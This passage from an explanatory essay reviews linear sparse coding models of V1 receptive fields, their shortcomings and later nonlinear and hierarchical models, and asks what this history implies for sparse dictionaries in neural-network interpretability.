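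Suppose a dictionary has three atoms in a plane, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), and there is a very small penalty on the total size of the latents. The input (1, 0) activates only the first atom, at about 1, and (0, 1) activates only the second. If the latents were a linear function of the input, the sum of these inputs, (1, 1), would activate both atoms. But the third atom can reproduce the sum alone at a weight of 1.41, which incurs a smaller penalty than two weights of 1. The first atom's latent therefore drops from about 1 to 0 when the second pattern is added, although the first pattern is still there.

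In their 1997 paper, Olshausen and Field suggested that competition of this kind might explain the weak nonlinearities that physiologists had found in simple cells. Competition also makes a unit's receptive field differ from its atom. When Olshausen and Field mapped each unit's receptive field with small spots of light, as a physiologist might, the fields were similar in form to the atoms but somewhat smaller, because competition makes a unit more selective.

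### How closely the atoms match recorded cells

In 1996, Olshausen and Field compared the average bandwidth and elongation of their atoms with those of simple cells. The atoms had a mean bandwidth of 1.1 octaves, so the highest spatial frequency an atom covered was about 2.1 times the lowest. For simple cells the figure is about 1.5 octaves, or 2.8 times. On average, the atoms were 1.3 times as long as they were wide, while the cells were about twice as long as they were wide. Olshausen and Field called the two "reasonably similar", which is fair, but the cells were more elongated and covered a wider range of frequencies.

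Averages also hide how much the cells vary. Ringach's later recordings from macaques included small round fields with no preferred orientation, fields with several parallel stripes, and long edge detectors. The original model produced mostly edge detectors. Bornschein and colleagues suggest that earlier physiologists rarely reported the round, or globular, fields because they often searched for cells using bars and stripes, which makes a cell with no preferred orientation hard to find. The 1996 model had therefore matched an incomplete description of V1 cells.

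Rehn and Sommer obtained the missing shapes by changing the penalty. Their sparse-set coding network adds a fixed penalty for each active unit, however strongly it responds. For a single atom of length 1, using a latent of size z removes z² from the squared error, so with a penalty of 0.04, a latent lowers the total of error and penalty only if it exceeds 0.2. An input of 0.1 then gives 0, and an input of 0.5 gives 0.5. The penalty on total activity in the earlier single-atom example also turned 0.1 into 0, but it shrank 0.5 to 0.3. The fixed penalty lets a few units respond at full strength while the rest stay at zero.

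*A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons* (Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese, 2011) describes Rehn and Sommer's algorithm as the only sparse coding method at the time whose receptive fields, learned from natural scenes alone, agreed quantitatively with V1. Another linear model, with four times as many units as pixels, had produced qualitatively the same range of shapes, but nobody had compared them numerically with recorded cells. However, Rehn and Sommer had set their model's level of sparsity by hand, choosing the value that best matched the recordings.

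Zylberberg and colleagues wanted to know whether cortex could learn such a code at all. In the earlier models, the change to atom aᵢ after each image is proportional to

zᵢ(x − Σⱼ zⱼaⱼ).

The sum includes every active unit, so updating a synapse would require the activity and receptive fields of neurons elsewhere in the network. SAILnet, a model by Zylberberg and colleagues, replaces the sum with the unit's own contribution, zᵢaᵢ, which depends only on signals available at the synapse. The two rules are identical when a single unit is active. Zylberberg and colleagues prove that they remain approximately equal, averaged over several images, when activity is very sparse and uncorrelated. SAILnet uses two further rules to keep activity sparse and uncorrelated. One strengthens inhibition between units that fire together, and the other adjusts each unit's threshold to hold its average firing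 rate near a target.

SAILnet's units also communicate in discrete spikes, as real neurons do. Its 1,536 units represented a patch of 256 pixel values with about 75 spikes on average. Adding up the units' receptive fields, each multiplied by that unit's spike count, gave a recognisable but imperfect copy of the image. A linear sum could therefore decode spikes that the network had produced nonlinearly.

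Zylberberg and colleagues compared the shapes of receptive fields by fitting each one with a Gabor function, a wave that fades out in every direction, and measuring the field's length and width in wave cycles. A small round field is short and narrow, an edge detector is long and narrow, and a field with many stripes is wide. The 299 SAILnet fields that they could fit covered the whole range of shapes among the macaque fields.

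This is a better test than comparing averages, but it covers only 116 of the 250 macaque receptive fields, because the fitting procedure failed on the rest. A model can also pass the test by producing the full range of shapes, even in the wrong proportions.

Bornschein and colleagues compared the share of globular fields that three models produced when trained on images. The models were a standard sparse coding model, a linear model whose latents were either on or off, and the occlusion model described in the first section, which gives each pixel the value of the strongest active atom instead of the sum. The last two estimated their sparsity from the images. The standard model produced the lowest share of globular fields, and the on-off linear model produced a somewhat higher one. The occlusion model produced by far the highest share and came closest to the high shares that physiologists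 had measured. It kept its lead over the on-off model when the researchers changed how they filtered the images or gave both models the same sparsity.

Bornschein and colleagues found that linear models can also produce many globular fields, but only with particular choices of sparsity and dictionary size. The linear assumption therefore seems adequate to explain the range of receptive fields in V1, but less adequate to explain how common each type is. This conclusion is tentative because the choice of filtering also changed the percentages.

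### What the authors claimed

Olshausen and Field mainly claimed that two objectives, preserving information and keeping the representation sparse, are sufficient to account for the principal spatial properties of simple cells. This is narrower than claiming that V1 performs sparse coding, because other objectives might also be sufficient. They phrased the subtitle of their 1997 paper on sparse coding as a question, "A strategy employed by V1?" They listed direction selectivity and the highly nonlinear responses of neurons at later stages of the visual pathway as challenges for later work.

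Olshausen and Field chose a linear model for the simple-cell stage of processing because the responses of these cells are "fairly linear". This property of the neurons doesn't imply that scenes are sums of their parts, and the earlier example of one object covering another showed that they are not. In a diagram of image models, Olshausen lists "sparse, linear causes" under edges and gives occlusion and three-dimensional structure a separate entry under surfaces.

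Linear models were also easier to optimise, which Bornschein and colleagues (2013) give as the reason researchers had studied nonlinear versions much less. They add that methods efficient enough for large nonlinear models had only just appeared. Until then, a linear model was a sensible first step, and it made predictions that physiologists could check. But its popularity was partly due to convenience, so it isn't good evidence that occlusion doesn't matter.

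### The argument from resemblance

The main argument that V1 probably codes images sparsely is that a model trained to do so develops units like those in V1. This argument is weaker if many other models would have developed the same units.

Many other objectives produce filters like those from sparse coding. Independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent causes, gives very similar ones. Olshausen and Field knew this in 1996 and saw it as support for sparse coding, because the related models also imposed sparseness. They expected that other objectives might give similar results, and guessed that those codes would also be sparse.

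*Nonlinear Hebbian learning as a unifying principle* (2016) explains why the results agree. It shows that sparse coding, independent component analysis and several models of plastic neural networks can all be rewritten as one kind of learning rule. A Hebbian rule strengthens a connection when the neurons on both sides of it are active. For a neuron with weights w and input x, the nonlinear version is

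change in w ∝ x · f(w·x),

where f is some nonlinear function. If the length of w stays fixed, this rule increases the average of F(w·x), where F is the function whose slope is f.

When f(u) = u, F is u²/2, and the neuron learns the direction with the most variance, as principal component analysis does. If the images are first filtered so that every direction has the same variance, such a neuron has nothing to learn. When f(u) = u³, F is u⁴/4, so large values dominate its average. For example, the input might always be 1 or −1 along one direction, but 0 for 99% of images and 10 or −10 for the rest along another. Both directions have a variance of 1, but the average fourth power is 1 for the first and 100 for the second, so the neuron learns the second, sparse direction.

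The directions along which natural images take rare, large values are mostly localised edges. A broad class of nonlinear functions therefore leads to oriented receptive fields, and the exact objective matters little. This makes the 1996 result more secure as a finding about images and learning, but less informative about V1. The resemblance between the learned features and V1 receptive fields is strong evidence against principal component analysis, which predicts the wrong shapes, but it doesn't distinguish sparse coding from independent component analysis, because both predict roughly the right ones.

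Linear sparse coding models an image as a sum of parts, whereas Bornschein and colleagues' occlusion model has the parts cover one another. Both produce many Gabor-like fields, so finding such edge detectors in V1 is little evidence for either account of how images are made.

Predicting the responses of neurons is a harder test of sparse coding than producing atoms that resemble their receptive fields. *Complexity and Diversity in Sparse Code Priors Improve Receptive Field Characterization* used sparse coding atoms as the first stage of convolutional networks that predicted the responses of macaque V1 neurons. These networks did much better than networks that used standard Gabor filters instead, especially for neurons that prefer complex patterns. The atoms therefore contain information about V1 that is missing from the textbook description of its neurons as edge detectors. However, the later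 stages of the networks were nonlinear, and the test did not show that V1 produces its responses through competition between atoms.

SAILnet makes predictions about wiring that could help with this. Its inhibitory connections are strongest between units with overlapping receptive fields, and their strengths follow a roughly lognormal distribution, with many weak connections and a few very strong ones. Other researchers had found a similar distribution for excitatory connections in rat V1. In cortex, inhibition between excitatory cells passes through at least one intermediate neuron, which makes this prediction hard to test.

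### Whether V1 responses are sparse

The theory also predicts that V1 neurons should respond sparsely to natural scenes. Physiologists often measure this for one neuron over time. If r is the firing rate in each of n movie frames, the index that Braun describes is

S = (1 − a)/(1 − 1/n), where a = (mean of r)²/(mean of r²).

A neuron that fires 4 spikes in each of four frames has S = 0. If it fires all 16 spikes in one of those frames, S = 1, and if it fires 8 in each of two, S = 0.67.

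In 2000 Vinje and Gallant recorded V1 neurons' responses to a movie made by moving a small window across a natural scene. When the window covered only a neuron's receptive field, the neuron responded to many parts of the movie. When the window also showed the surrounding area, the neuron became more selective and its response became sparser. Linear sparse coding predicts the direction of this change, since a larger image activates more units that compete with the neuron.

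Zylberberg and colleagues, reviewing the evidence in 2011, described it as mixed, with some studies of cortex finding sparse activity, others dense activity, and others a mixture. Researchers also had no agreed standard for how sparse a response has to be. There was better evidence that responses became sparser and correlations between neurons fell as the stimulus covered more of the visual field, and that inhibitory connections caused both changes.

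Even if V1 responses were clearly sparse, their purpose would remain an open question. *V1 and information coding* argues that V1 is unlikely to exist for efficiency. Most of the redundancy in images lies in pairwise correlations, and the retina has already removed much of it. The remaining higher-order redundancy contains much of the useful information about objects, so removing it would be a strange aim for the largest area of the cortex. V1 also doesn't save neurons, since it has about forty cells for every thalamic cell that supplies it, by Braun's figure.

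Defenders of sparse coding can answer that it saves activity instead, since most of those cells are silent at any moment. Olshausen gives another reason, that sparse codes balance capacity against ease of decoding. If each of 100 neurons stood for one thing, they could represent 100 things. If any combination could be active, they could represent about 10³⁰, but the code would be hard for later stages to decode. With exactly five active at a time, there are about 75 million combinations, and the code is still easy to decode. This argument for sparseness doesn't require V1 to compress anything or images to be linear sums.

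## Why vision science moved to nonlinear and hierarchical models

Linear sparse coding accounted for the shapes of V1 receptive fields, but it explained much less about how V1 neurons respond to natural scenes. When physiologists tested models of V1 on films of natural scenes in the early 2000s, the models predicted the neurons' responses poorly. Meanwhile, researchers studying the statistics of photographs had found that the weights in a linear code depend on one another, although the models assumed they were independent. These problems led to several new kinds of model, only some of which developed from models that sum dictionary atoms.

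### The other 85% of V1

By 2004, Olshausen, one of the inventors of sparse coding, thought that most of V1 was still unexplained. In *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*, he multiplied two estimates from his work with Field. Physiologists had adequately sampled about 40% of the neurons in V1, and models could predict 30 to 40% of the variance in those neurons' responses under natural conditions. The product is 12 to 16%, which leaves about 85% unexplained.

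Electrodes miss some neurons because their electrical signals are small, and physiologists pass over others that don't respond to the usual stimuli. Olshausen put each group at 5–10% of the total. A much larger group, 50–60%, fires too rarely for physiologists to notice. In one case Olshausen considers, neurons' average rates follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 spike per second, so 63% of neurons fire less than once a second. A physiologist who finds only the other 37% will measure an average of 2 spikes per second, twice the true average. A sparse code would produce many rarely active neurons, so this part of the 85% isn't evidence against sparse coding.

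Olshausen based the other estimate partly on recordings from anaesthetised cats that had been shown films. To predict each neuron's response, he and his colleagues mapped its receptive field with an artificial pattern, summed the film's pixels over space and time, weighted by this map, and passed the result through a threshold and a power function. The predicted and actual responses mostly correlated at well below 0.5, and even a correlation of 0.5 means that a model explains only 25% of the variance.

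Models predict neural responses less accurately further along the visual pathway. *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?*, a 2005 review by Carandini, Demb and colleagues, gives an example from the retina in which a linear filter followed by a fixed nonlinear function explained 81% of the variance in a cell's response to a flickering spot. In the thalamus, which relays signals from the eye to V1, a linear model predicts nearly every burst of activity but often gets its size wrong. In V1, models also miss some bursts and predict others that don't happen. Jack Gallant, a coauthor of the review, estimated that conventional models explained about 40% of the explainable variance in V1 and about 10% in a later area called V4.

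The 85% figure doesn't measure how nonlinear V1 is. Multiplying by 0.4 counts every unsampled neuron as unexplained. If the existing models worked equally well on those neurons, the unexplained share would be 60–70%. The models were also partly nonlinear, since one of the two kinds behind the 30–40% estimate allowed for neurons that respond to a pattern wherever its light and dark parts fall. Noise is a smaller problem, because Gallant's 40% already excludes variation between repeated showings of the same film.

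Carandini and colleagues disagreed among themselves about how well anyone understood V1. Apparently nobody had yet built a V1 model with many of the known time-dependent nonlinear effects and tested it on films, so doing that might have narrowed the gap. Olshausen, who contributed to the review, doubted that adding these effects would be enough. He suspected that a neuron's response depends heavily on other neurons in the network, since less than 5% of the excitatory input to V1's main input layer comes from the thalamus.

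### Uncorrelated weights that are not independent

Linear sparse coding treats the weights on different atoms as independent. *Natural Image Statistics and Divisive Normalization* (Wainwright, Schwartz and Simoncelli, 2001) tested this by applying oriented filters of several sizes to photographs and comparing the outputs of neighbouring filters. The average output of one filter was close to zero whatever the output of the other, so the two were uncorrelated. But one filter's output varied much more when the other's was large, whether positive or negative, so they were not independent. A plot of one output against the other is shaped like a bow tie.

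An edge in a photograph produces this pattern because it affects several filters at once. Its exact position and angle determine the sign of each output, while its contrast scales all of them together. Wainwright and colleagues found the same dependence with filters chosen to make their outputs as independent as possible, but did not find it in images made of random pixels.

*Scale Mixtures of Gaussians and the Statistics of Natural Images* proposed a model with this property. In the notation of Simoncelli (2005), in *Statistical Modeling of Photographic Images*, the outputs of a group of neighbouring filters are

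x = √z · u,

where u is a vector of Gaussian values, one for each filter, and z is a single positive number that the whole group shares. The model calls for z to be independent of u.

Suppose u contains two independent values, each with a variance of 1. Suppose also that √z is 1 in smooth parts of the image and 3 near edges, and that both are equally common. The outputs x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated because their signs are unrelated. Over the whole image, each has a standard deviation of about 2.2. But if x₁ is above 3 or below −3, the probability that √z is 3 rises from 50% to 99%, and the standard deviation of x₂ rises to about 3. Mixing the two levels of contrast gives more values near zero and more extreme values than a single Gaussian would. Filter outputs can therefore look sparse just because contrast varies from place to place.

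No further linear step can remove this dependence. For any constants a and b,

a·x₁ + b·x₂ = √z · (a·u₁ + b·u₂),

so every new combination still contains the shared factor √z.

The improvement over independent weights is large enough to matter in practice. Simoncelli used three models to remove noise from a photograph with a signal-to-noise ratio of 22.1 decibels. A Gaussian model raised the ratio to 27.9, a model with sparse but independent weights to 29.2, and a scale mixture to 30.9. The sparse model left 27% less squared error than the Gaussian model, and the scale mixture, which adds the shared factor, left 31% less than the sparse model. These figures are for one image, though Simoncelli reports substantial gains across a wide range of images and noise levels.

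### Dividing by the neighbours

If √z were known, dividing by it would leave u, whose entries are independent in the example above. A visual system can't observe z directly, but it can estimate z from nearby filters. Wainwright and colleagues therefore replace each linear output Lⱼ with

Rⱼ = Lⱼ² / (σⱼ² + Σₖ wⱼₖLₖ²).

The sum runs over neighbouring filters. The weight wⱼₖ is large when filter k's output predicts the size of filter j's output well, and the constant σⱼ² accounts for the variation that the neighbours can't predict. This operation is called divisive normalisation.

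For example, suppose σⱼ² is 1, Lⱼ is 2 and the weighted sum over the neighbours is 4. Then Rⱼ is 4/5, or 0.8. If the image's contrast increases fivefold, Lⱼ² and the weighted sum both rise from 4 to 100, but Rⱼ rises only to 100/101, or 0.99. If Lⱼ rises to 10 while the neighbours stay the same, Rⱼ is 20. The normalised response therefore depends mainly on how large a filter's output is relative to its neighbours', and much less on overall contrast.

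David Heeger had introduced divisive normalisation in 1992 to describe how V1 neurons behave. The work on photographs gave a reason for it by showing that division reduces a kind of redundancy that linear filters leave behind. *Natural signal statistics and sensory gain control* (Schwartz and Simoncelli, 2001) describes the combination of filtering and division as well suited to encoding natural signals efficiently.

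Wainwright and colleagues set the weights and constants using four photographs and no recordings of neurons. They then compared the model's response to gratings with that of a typical V1 cell in a macaque. As contrast rises, the cell's response levels off, and it does so at a lower level for a grating 30 degrees away from the cell's preferred angle. The model does the same because such a grating drives the neighbours more strongly relative to the cell itself. The model also offers an explanation for adaptation. After a period of high contrast, the best value of σⱼ rises in proportion to the contrast, so the neuron needs a stronger stimulus to give the same response. The match to neurons was qualitative, but the model had less freedom to fit them than one adjusted to recordings.

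Competition in sparse coding also makes neurons suppress one another, but mainly by subtraction. If a neuron's unsuppressed responses to two stimuli are 10 and 4, subtracting 4 leaves 6 and 0, while dividing by 2 leaves 5 and 2. Wainwright and colleagues report that when a grating surrounds a V1 neuron's receptive field, the suppression appears to be mostly divisive. This favours normalisation, although sparse coding correctly predicts that suppression occurs.

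A scale mixture doesn't capture all the structure of photographs. If it did, dividing the outputs by √z would make them look like Gaussian noise. Simoncelli found that the signs of the outputs still formed patterns, and that the places with high variance lay along lines and contours. One shared factor per neighbourhood can't describe these arrangements. *Density Modeling of Images using a Generalized Normalization Transformation* (2015) extended the division to make whole patches of natural images close to Gaussian. Methods that transform each output separately can need a very deep network to do this, so a better nonlinearity can sometimes replace depth.

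### A second layer for patterns of variation

Many V1 neurons, called complex cells, respond to an oriented bar whether it is light on a dark background or dark on a light one. A linear filter can't do this, because reversing the contrast reverses the sign of its output. In the usual model, which Carandini and colleagues describe, a complex cell sums the squared outputs of two filters that have the same orientation but are shifted by a quarter of a cycle relative to each other. As a grating drifts past, the filter outputs vary as cos θ and sin θ, so the cell's response, cos²θ + sin²θ, stays at 1.

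This model describes complex cells without explaining why they exist. In 2005, Karklin and Lewicki argued in *Is Early Vision Optimized for Extracting Higher-order Dependencies?* that linear models ignore neurons' nonlinear behaviour and also miss subtler properties of their receptive fields. Some earlier hierarchical models had a second layer, but researchers fixed its connections by hand to make the probabilities easier to calculate. Karklin and Lewicki instead learned these connections from images.

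Their 2009 model is the better known one. Karklin and Lewicki (2009), in *Emergence of complex cell properties by learning to generalize in natural scenes*, propose that higher-level neurons describe the kind of variation in a patch of image instead of its exact pixels. Grass, for example, produces many different patches that all vary mostly along near-vertical directions. The model treats each patch as a sample from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero, and its second-layer units, yⱼ, set the covariance matrix C, which specifies how much the patch tends to vary in each direction:

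log C = Σⱼ yⱼAⱼ, where Aⱼ = Σₖ wⱼₖbₖbₖᵀ.

Each bₖ is a pattern of pixels, and wⱼₖ specifies whether unit j increases or decreases variation along that pattern. Taking the logarithm keeps all the variances positive.

A case with one unit and two perpendicular patterns, vertical stripes and horizontal stripes, shows how the model produces complex cells. Let the weights be +1 for vertical and −1 for horizontal. When y is 0, the variance along both patterns is 1. When y is 1, it is 2.72 along the vertical pattern and 0.37 along the horizontal one. Let v and h be the amounts of vertical and horizontal pattern in a patch. Apart from a constant, the log probability of the patch is

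−½(e⁻ʸv² + eʸh²).

At y = 0 its slope is ½(v² − h²), so vertical stripes raise y and horizontal stripes lower it. The slope depends only on the squares, so reversing light and dark doesn't change it. If the unit also has a weight of +1 on a shifted copy of the vertical stripes, it adds two squares, as the usual model of a complex cell does. Horizontal stripes suppress the unit because their weight is negative.

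When Karklin and Lewicki trained the model on natural scenes, its units developed a range of properties that physiologists had observed in complex cells. As evidence, this resemblance to V1 has the same weakness as the 1996 result on simple cells, since another objective might have produced similar units.

The model still contains a sparse weighted sum, but it adds dictionary matrices Aⱼ to form the logarithm of a covariance matrix, whereas linear sparse coding adds patterns of pixels to form an image. A scale mixture is more restricted than this model because its single number can only raise or lower all the variances in a neighbourhood together.

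### Occlusion and globular receptive fields

Bornschein and colleagues changed the rule for combining atoms, whereas the models described so far changed what determines the weights. Their occlusion model produced the most globular receptive fields. It also had striped fields that were closer in average shape to those of macaque neurons, and used far fewer active units per patch than its linear counterpart. Two earlier linear models had also produced many globular fields, but only with particular settings. *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes* later tested SAILnet, the spiking network with a linear readout, against all 250 macaque fields instead of the 116 in the original comparison. The benchmark for each field was its best match among the other macaque fields, and the paper reported a quantitative match between SAILnet and the recordings.

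### Measuring fit by likelihood

Researchers can compare these models by likelihood, the probability each assigns to photographs it wasn't trained on, as well as by resemblance to V1. Matthias Bethge and his colleagues made a series of likelihood comparisons, which give little support to the idea that edge-like filters or extra layers are valuable in themselves.

*Factorial coding of natural images* (Bethge, 2006) measured how much statistical dependence different linear transforms remove. Independent component analysis, which learns edge-like filters similar to those of sparse coding, did at most a few per cent better than transforms that only remove correlations. *Natural Image Coding in V1* (Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge, 2009) found that independent component analysis fitted photographs less well than a simple model that has no preferred orientations but lets the overall contrast of a patch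 vary, as a scale mixture does.

Depth did not guarantee a better fit either. *In All Likelihood, Deep Belief Is Not Enough* (Theis, Gerwinn and colleagues, 2011) estimated the likelihood of a deep belief network, a generative model with several layers. Researchers had judged such networks mainly by the images they produced. The network was not a particularly good model of natural image patches compared with simpler models. These results concern small patches and the deep models of the time, so they don't show that depth is useless for whole images.

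### Predicting V1 with deep networks

Deep networks predicted neurons' responses much better than linear-nonlinear models, which apply a linear filter and pass the result through a nonlinear function. In *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons*, Du, Núñez-Ochoa and colleagues (2025) recorded from mouse V1 while showing tens of thousands of natural images, then fitted networks of different depths to the responses. They used a linear-nonlinear model as the baseline and scored each model by the share of explainable variance it predicted on new images.

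| Model of mouse V1 | Explainable variance predicted |
|---|---|
| Linear-nonlinear | 31% |
| One convolutional layer | 61% |
| Two convolutional layers | 71% |
| Three convolutional layers | 73% |
| Four convolutional layers | 73% |

Replacing the linear-nonlinear model with a network with one convolutional layer accounted for 30 of the 42 percentage points gained. This layer applies a set of filters across the image, and a final step combines their outputs separately for each neuron. The second layer added 10 points and the third only 2.

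The pattern was similar in monkeys. Du and colleagues reanalysed recordings of 166 neurons from a 2019 study by Cadena and colleagues, whose best model had predicted 50% of the explainable variance. A two-layer network reached 56%, and a four-layer network did no better. The 2019 model was considerably deeper, so its extra layers were unnecessary.

Some of the apparent need for depth came from other design choices. On the mouse data, an earlier type of network scored 37% with one layer and needed three to reach 67%. The new networks did better with fewer layers mainly because their final step could combine information from a larger area of the image. The same kind of score had been only 44% on another dataset, and Du and colleagues think this was probably because that dataset had noisier recordings and about a sixth as many training images.

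The first layer of these networks needed only 16 filters. In both species, these looked like small striped patches or a spot with a contrasting surround, much like the atoms of sparse coding. The second layer needed about 320 units to cover all the neurons, but when Du and colleagues fitted each neuron separately, the average neuron used only 32 units in mice and 7 in monkeys. Familiar linear filters are therefore still a good first stage, and they mainly lack a nonlinear way to combine their outputs.

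Building knowledge of V1's wiring into a model can also improve its predictions. In *Model Constrained by Visual Hierarchy Improves Prediction of Neural Responses*, Antolík, Hofer and colleagues (2016) fitted many neurons together because nearby V1 neurons share inputs, which improved predictions. Du and colleagues found almost no advantage in fitting neurons together in either species, so the benefit seems to depend on the model or the data.

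These scores can't be compared directly with the 85% estimate. Olshausen was concerned with films, while Du and colleagues showed still images and analysed only the neurons that responded reliably, which were 14,504 of the 29,608 they recorded. Olshausen might have multiplied that share by 73%, which gives 36%. But some of the remaining activity in mouse V1 reflects what the animal is doing, and no model of images alone could predict that.

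The comparison is also weaker evidence against linear dictionaries than it seems. A linear-nonlinear model applies a linear filter to its input, while sparse coding produces its output as a linear sum of dictionary elements and finds its latents through competition. The poor score of 31% is therefore evidence against linear filtering, which sparse coding had already replaced with competition among latents.

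### Hierarchical generative models

The networks that Du and colleagues used learn from neurons' responses, so they can predict V1 without explaining why it responds as it does. Deep generative models return to the approach of 1996, in which a model learns only from images and researchers then compare it with the brain. A common type is the variational autoencoder (VAE), which trains one network to generate images from latents and another to estimate the latents from an image. In a hierarchical VAE, higher latents z₂ also determine which values of the lower latents z₁ are likely, so the probability of an image x and its latents is

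p(x, z₁, z₂) = p(x | z₁) · p(z₁ | z₂) · p(z₂).

The middle factor replaces the assumption that the lower latents are independent. It also implies that context should affect early visual responses. Suppose the image evidence for a line segment indicates a strength of 0, with a variance of 1, but the higher level's prediction from the surrounding contour is 2, also with a variance of 1. If both are Gaussian, the best estimate is their average, 1, so a neuron that represents this estimate would respond to a line that isn't there. A sparse coding model with independent latents has no such prediction from context.

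Csikor, Meszéna and colleagues (2023), in *Top-down perceptual inference shaping the activity of early visual cortex*, trained a hierarchical model of this kind on natural images and compared it with experiments on V1 and the next area, V2. Its higher level became sensitive to texture statistics, as V2 neurons are. The model also reproduced signs that higher areas influence V1, both in neurons' average responses and in how their responses vary together from trial to trial. This addresses Olshausen's complaint that models leave out the rest of the network. The result can't be ranked against the 56% that Du and colleagues achieved in monkeys, because reproducing known effects is a different test from predicting individual neurons' responses.

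### Which failures came from linearity

The dependence between weights is the best-documented failure, and a scale mixture can correct it while keeping the linear sum. It changes only the probabilities of the weights, so one can still rebuild the image exactly by multiplying each atom by its weight and adding the results. The mistake was assuming independence, though Wainwright and colleagues point out that images would be unlikely to have independent linear parts when objects hide one another.

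Occlusion directly violates linearity, but its effect on V1 is less certain. The main evidence is the proportion of globular receptive fields, which also depends on other modelling choices.

Complex cells respond about equally to a pattern and its negative. The latents of a linear dictionary can't all do this, because the dictionary would then reconstruct both patterns as the same image. Some latents must encode the sign, and a unit that ignores it needs a further nonlinear step. This is a problem only if the code is supposed to group similar images together. Olshausen and Field trained their dictionary to reconstruct pixels, which requires keeping the sign. Their model therefore lacked complex cells as much because of its objective as because it had no second layer.

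Depth matters least in V1, where two layers were enough to predict responses to still images. It probably matters more in later areas such as V4, where conventional models did much worse. Deep networks also succeed partly because researchers train them directly on neurons' responses, while sparse coding models have to match neurons without that training.

Linear codes remained in use where their assumptions cause little error. Image compression and noise removal long relied on linear wavelet transforms, combined with a nonlinear model of how the coefficients vary together. In neuroscience, sparse coding is still the first stage of some V1 models, including those in *Complexity and Diversity in Sparse Code Priors Improve Receptive Field Characterization*.

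## Whether the vision precedent applies to neural networks

The history of vision science suggests an argument against relying on linear dictionaries to explain neural networks. In steps, it runs:

1. Linear dictionaries gave striking early results in vision.
2. Vision scientists knew that the dictionaries ignored some nonlinearities, and set these aside.
3. Richer models later did better.
4. Interpretability researchers have repeated the first two steps.
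5. They should therefore expect richer models to overtake their dictionaries too.

Several researchers have compared the two fields, but they draw different lessons from the comparison.

### Lessons that researchers have drawn

Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, makes a similar argument. He uses Thomas Kuhn's account of science, in which a field works within shared assumptions until unsolved anomalies cause a crisis. Interpretability researchers first studied single neurons, and their first crisis came when many neurons proved polysemantic, as neuroscientists had long observed in brains. They then adopted sparse dictionaries, which computational neuroscientists already knew well. By June 2025 Sharkey thought a second crisis had begun, because dictionaries split and absorbed features, nobody could define a feature satisfactorily, and practical results were mixed.

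Sharkey tentatively proposes replacing dictionaries with parameter decomposition, which models a network's weights instead of its activations. It writes the weights as a sum of components, chosen so that only a few are needed for each input. Suppose a layer doubles its first input and triples its second. Its weights are the sum of a component that only doubles the first input and one that only triples the second. For the input (1, 0), removing the tripling component doesn't change the output. The components have to add up to the real weights, so no mechanism can go missing, although a reader objected in the comments on *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* that one large component might remain that nobody can explain. The proposal would therefore replace one sparse sum with another. Vision science offers no precedent for it, which Sharkey suggests may be because synapses are so hard to measure.

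Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, tell a different history, in which neuroscientists moved from studying single selective neurons to studying populations, and then to studying how population activity changes over time. They think research on image-recognition networks has followed a similar path. They warn that a unit a method finds is not necessarily part of the mechanism. For example, researchers can decode an object's category from much of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise the object. Likewise, the units a nonlinear dictionary finds would not necessarily be part of the network's mechanism.

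Klindt and colleagues come close to the opposite conclusion. They argue that trained networks undo the nonlinearity of images, which implies that sparse coding should suit activations better than pixels. But they expect additivity to be only approximate for variables such as an object's pose, which don't fit on a straight line. Olshausen gave them feedback on the paper, which doesn't mean he endorses it.

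### How well the history supports the argument

In *What Sparseness Means for Brains, AI, and Learning*, Graham finds it remarkable that V1-like atoms emerged in early vision work without supervision, but he also notes that convolutional networks trained with labels had learned similar filters before 1996. He takes this as evidence that efficient learning leads to sparseness. Because convolutional networks learned similar filters, the V1-like atoms were never strong evidence for a linear model in particular.

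Vision scientists only partly set the nonlinearities aside. *What I think the other 85% is doing*, a set of slides by Olshausen from around 2004, listed three problems with the sparse coding model: a small change in the image could drastically change the latents, the latents depended on one another, and it was unclear how to extend a linear model to a hierarchy. Other researchers were already working on the dependence between latents, but occlusion received less attention and remained understudied for longer.

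The claim that richer models did better groups together different kinds of change. Scale mixtures corrected the assumption of independence but kept the linear sum. Adding layers alone did not improve deep belief networks. Deep networks did predict V1 better than the baseline, but that baseline was linear filtering, not sparse coding. This history is therefore better evidence for correcting particular assumptions than for abandoning linear sums.

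The early steps in interpretability also differed somewhat from those in vision. Olshausen and Field could compare their atoms with recordings from real neurons, whereas researchers have mostly judged SAE latents by whether people or language models can describe them. This is weaker evidence, since *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that scores based on such descriptions don't distinguish a trained network from a random one. Interpretability researchers also took up the known nonlinearities sooner. Sharkey dates the use of sparse dictionaries on modern networks to 2022 and 2023, and Engels and colleagues published their work on circular features in 2024. In vision, Karklin and Lewicki's learned second layer came nine years after the 1996 atoms.

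### What the two uses of dictionaries share

Both fields fit dictionaries with nearly the same objective, and *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) treats SAEs as an approximation to sparse coding. Neither objective measures what later brain areas or network layers do with the signal.

The usual penalty also assumes that latents are independent. Olshausen's slides give the probability of a set of latents as

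P(z₁, …, zₙ) = P(z₁) · P(z₂) · … · P(zₙ), where P(zᵢ) is proportional to e^(−S(zᵢ)).

The negative logarithm of this product is the sum of penalties S(z₁) + … + S(zₙ), plus a constant. Adding up a separate penalty for each latent is therefore equivalent to assuming that the latents are independent, so SAEs with such a penalty make the same assumption that failed for photographs.

The independence assumption fails for language too. Suppose a "starts with L" feature is active on 10% of words and a "London" feature on 1%. If they were independent, both would be active on 0.1% of words, but both are active on 1%, because "London" starts with L. SAEs that cap the number of active latents have no sparsity penalty, but they don't model which latents occur together either. Better models of the dependence between latents helped with photographs, so they might help with activations too.

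Researchers in both fields also responded by grouping atoms. In his slides, Olshausen proposed giving each part of an image two patterns, φᵢ and ψᵢ, instead of one:

image = Σᵢ aᵢ(cos αᵢ · φᵢ + sin αᵢ · ψᵢ).

The amplitude aᵢ measures how strongly the part is present, and the phase αᵢ can represent a small shift in its position. The weekly circle in the first section has the same form, with an amplitude and an angle for each feature. Two decades later, Engels and colleagues proposed a similar grouping for language models.

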